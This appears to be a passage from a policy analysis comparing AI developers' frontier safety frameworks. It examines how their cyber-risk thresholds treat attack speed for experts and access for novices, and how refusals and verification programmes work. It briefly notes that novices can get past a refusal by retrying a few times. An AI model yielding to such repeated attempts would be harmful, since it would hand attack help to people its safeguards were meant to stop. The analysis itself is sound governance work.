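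A safeguard achieves this only if it stops people rather than delaying them. A novice who gets past a refusal after three more attempts has lost some time but can still attack. Refusals also burden defenders, who often need the same help. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic therefore blocks clearly prohibited requests as they arrive and handles riskier requests with legitimate uses through a verification programme for people who do defensive work. Such safeguards don't affect attackers who run a model on their own computers.

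### How developers' thresholds treat speed and access

AI developers publish frameworks in which they set capability thresholds and promise further tests or stronger safeguards if a model crosses one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that most cyber thresholds concern either help for people with little expertise or attacks that an AI system carries out by itself from start to finish.

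Speed appears in that consensus mainly as a benefit to novices. The Forum describes a critical threshold as help that meaningfully reduces the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers need. Frameworks generally don't cover what highly skilled, well-resourced groups might gain, although the Forum acknowledges that these groups may be able to do the most harm. Under a literal reading of the Forum's description, a 2.2-fold speedup for novices could count toward such a threshold, but a 1.4-fold speedup for experts could not.

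Developers differ in their wording. The table's rows for Amazon, Anthropic and Meta come from the Forum's February 2026 report. The other two rows come from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Developer | Who gains the ability | How speed comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, with roughly undergraduate knowledge of hacking | Indirectly, through automation |
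| Anthropic | Anyone | Indirectly, by enhancing or automating sophisticated attacks |
| Google | Anyone | Not mentioned |
| Meta (its "Cyber 2" threshold) | Anyone, since the model does the work | The model exploits new flaws before defenders can find and patch them |
| OpenAI (Tier 2 of 3) | Small organisations | The model removes bottlenecks to running more attacks |

Meta's is the only one of these thresholds that compares the speed of attack with the speed of patching. To test for it, evaluators would need the software's patch times as well as the model's attack times. The later version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, defines its thresholds by how much a model contributes to scenarios that could end in catastrophe.

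Google's threshold for hacking is enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Faster experts and new novices could both count, because the definition depends on total harm rather than on who causes it. Google's threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, however, specifies attackers with low to medium resources. To apply the hacking threshold, Google has to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they attack and how much damage they do. As the invented example shows, changing such estimates can easily reverse the answer.

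OpenAI's definition of cyber risk covers both effects, lower barriers to entry and greater impact. Tier 2 is close to the expert case, because removing a bottleneck lets an existing group run more operations. But the framework's severe harms include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If each of the 3,600 extra novice successes cost its victim $500,000, the total would be $1.8 billion, but each incident would be far below the $1 billion threshold. The Forum lists as an open question for the whole industry whether to judge uplift by many novices' combined effect or by what one attacker could do.

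Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that meets the High definition until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a model that meets the Critical definition it also requires safeguards during development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

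None of the thresholds in the table sets a number for speed or access, and the Forum notes that developers must judge what counts as "significant" uplift. Timed trials could supply both numbers. A speed threshold could compare experts' median time with AI against the time defenders need to detect and stop an attack. An access threshold could specify the share of novices who break into a fully patched network within 40 hours of work.
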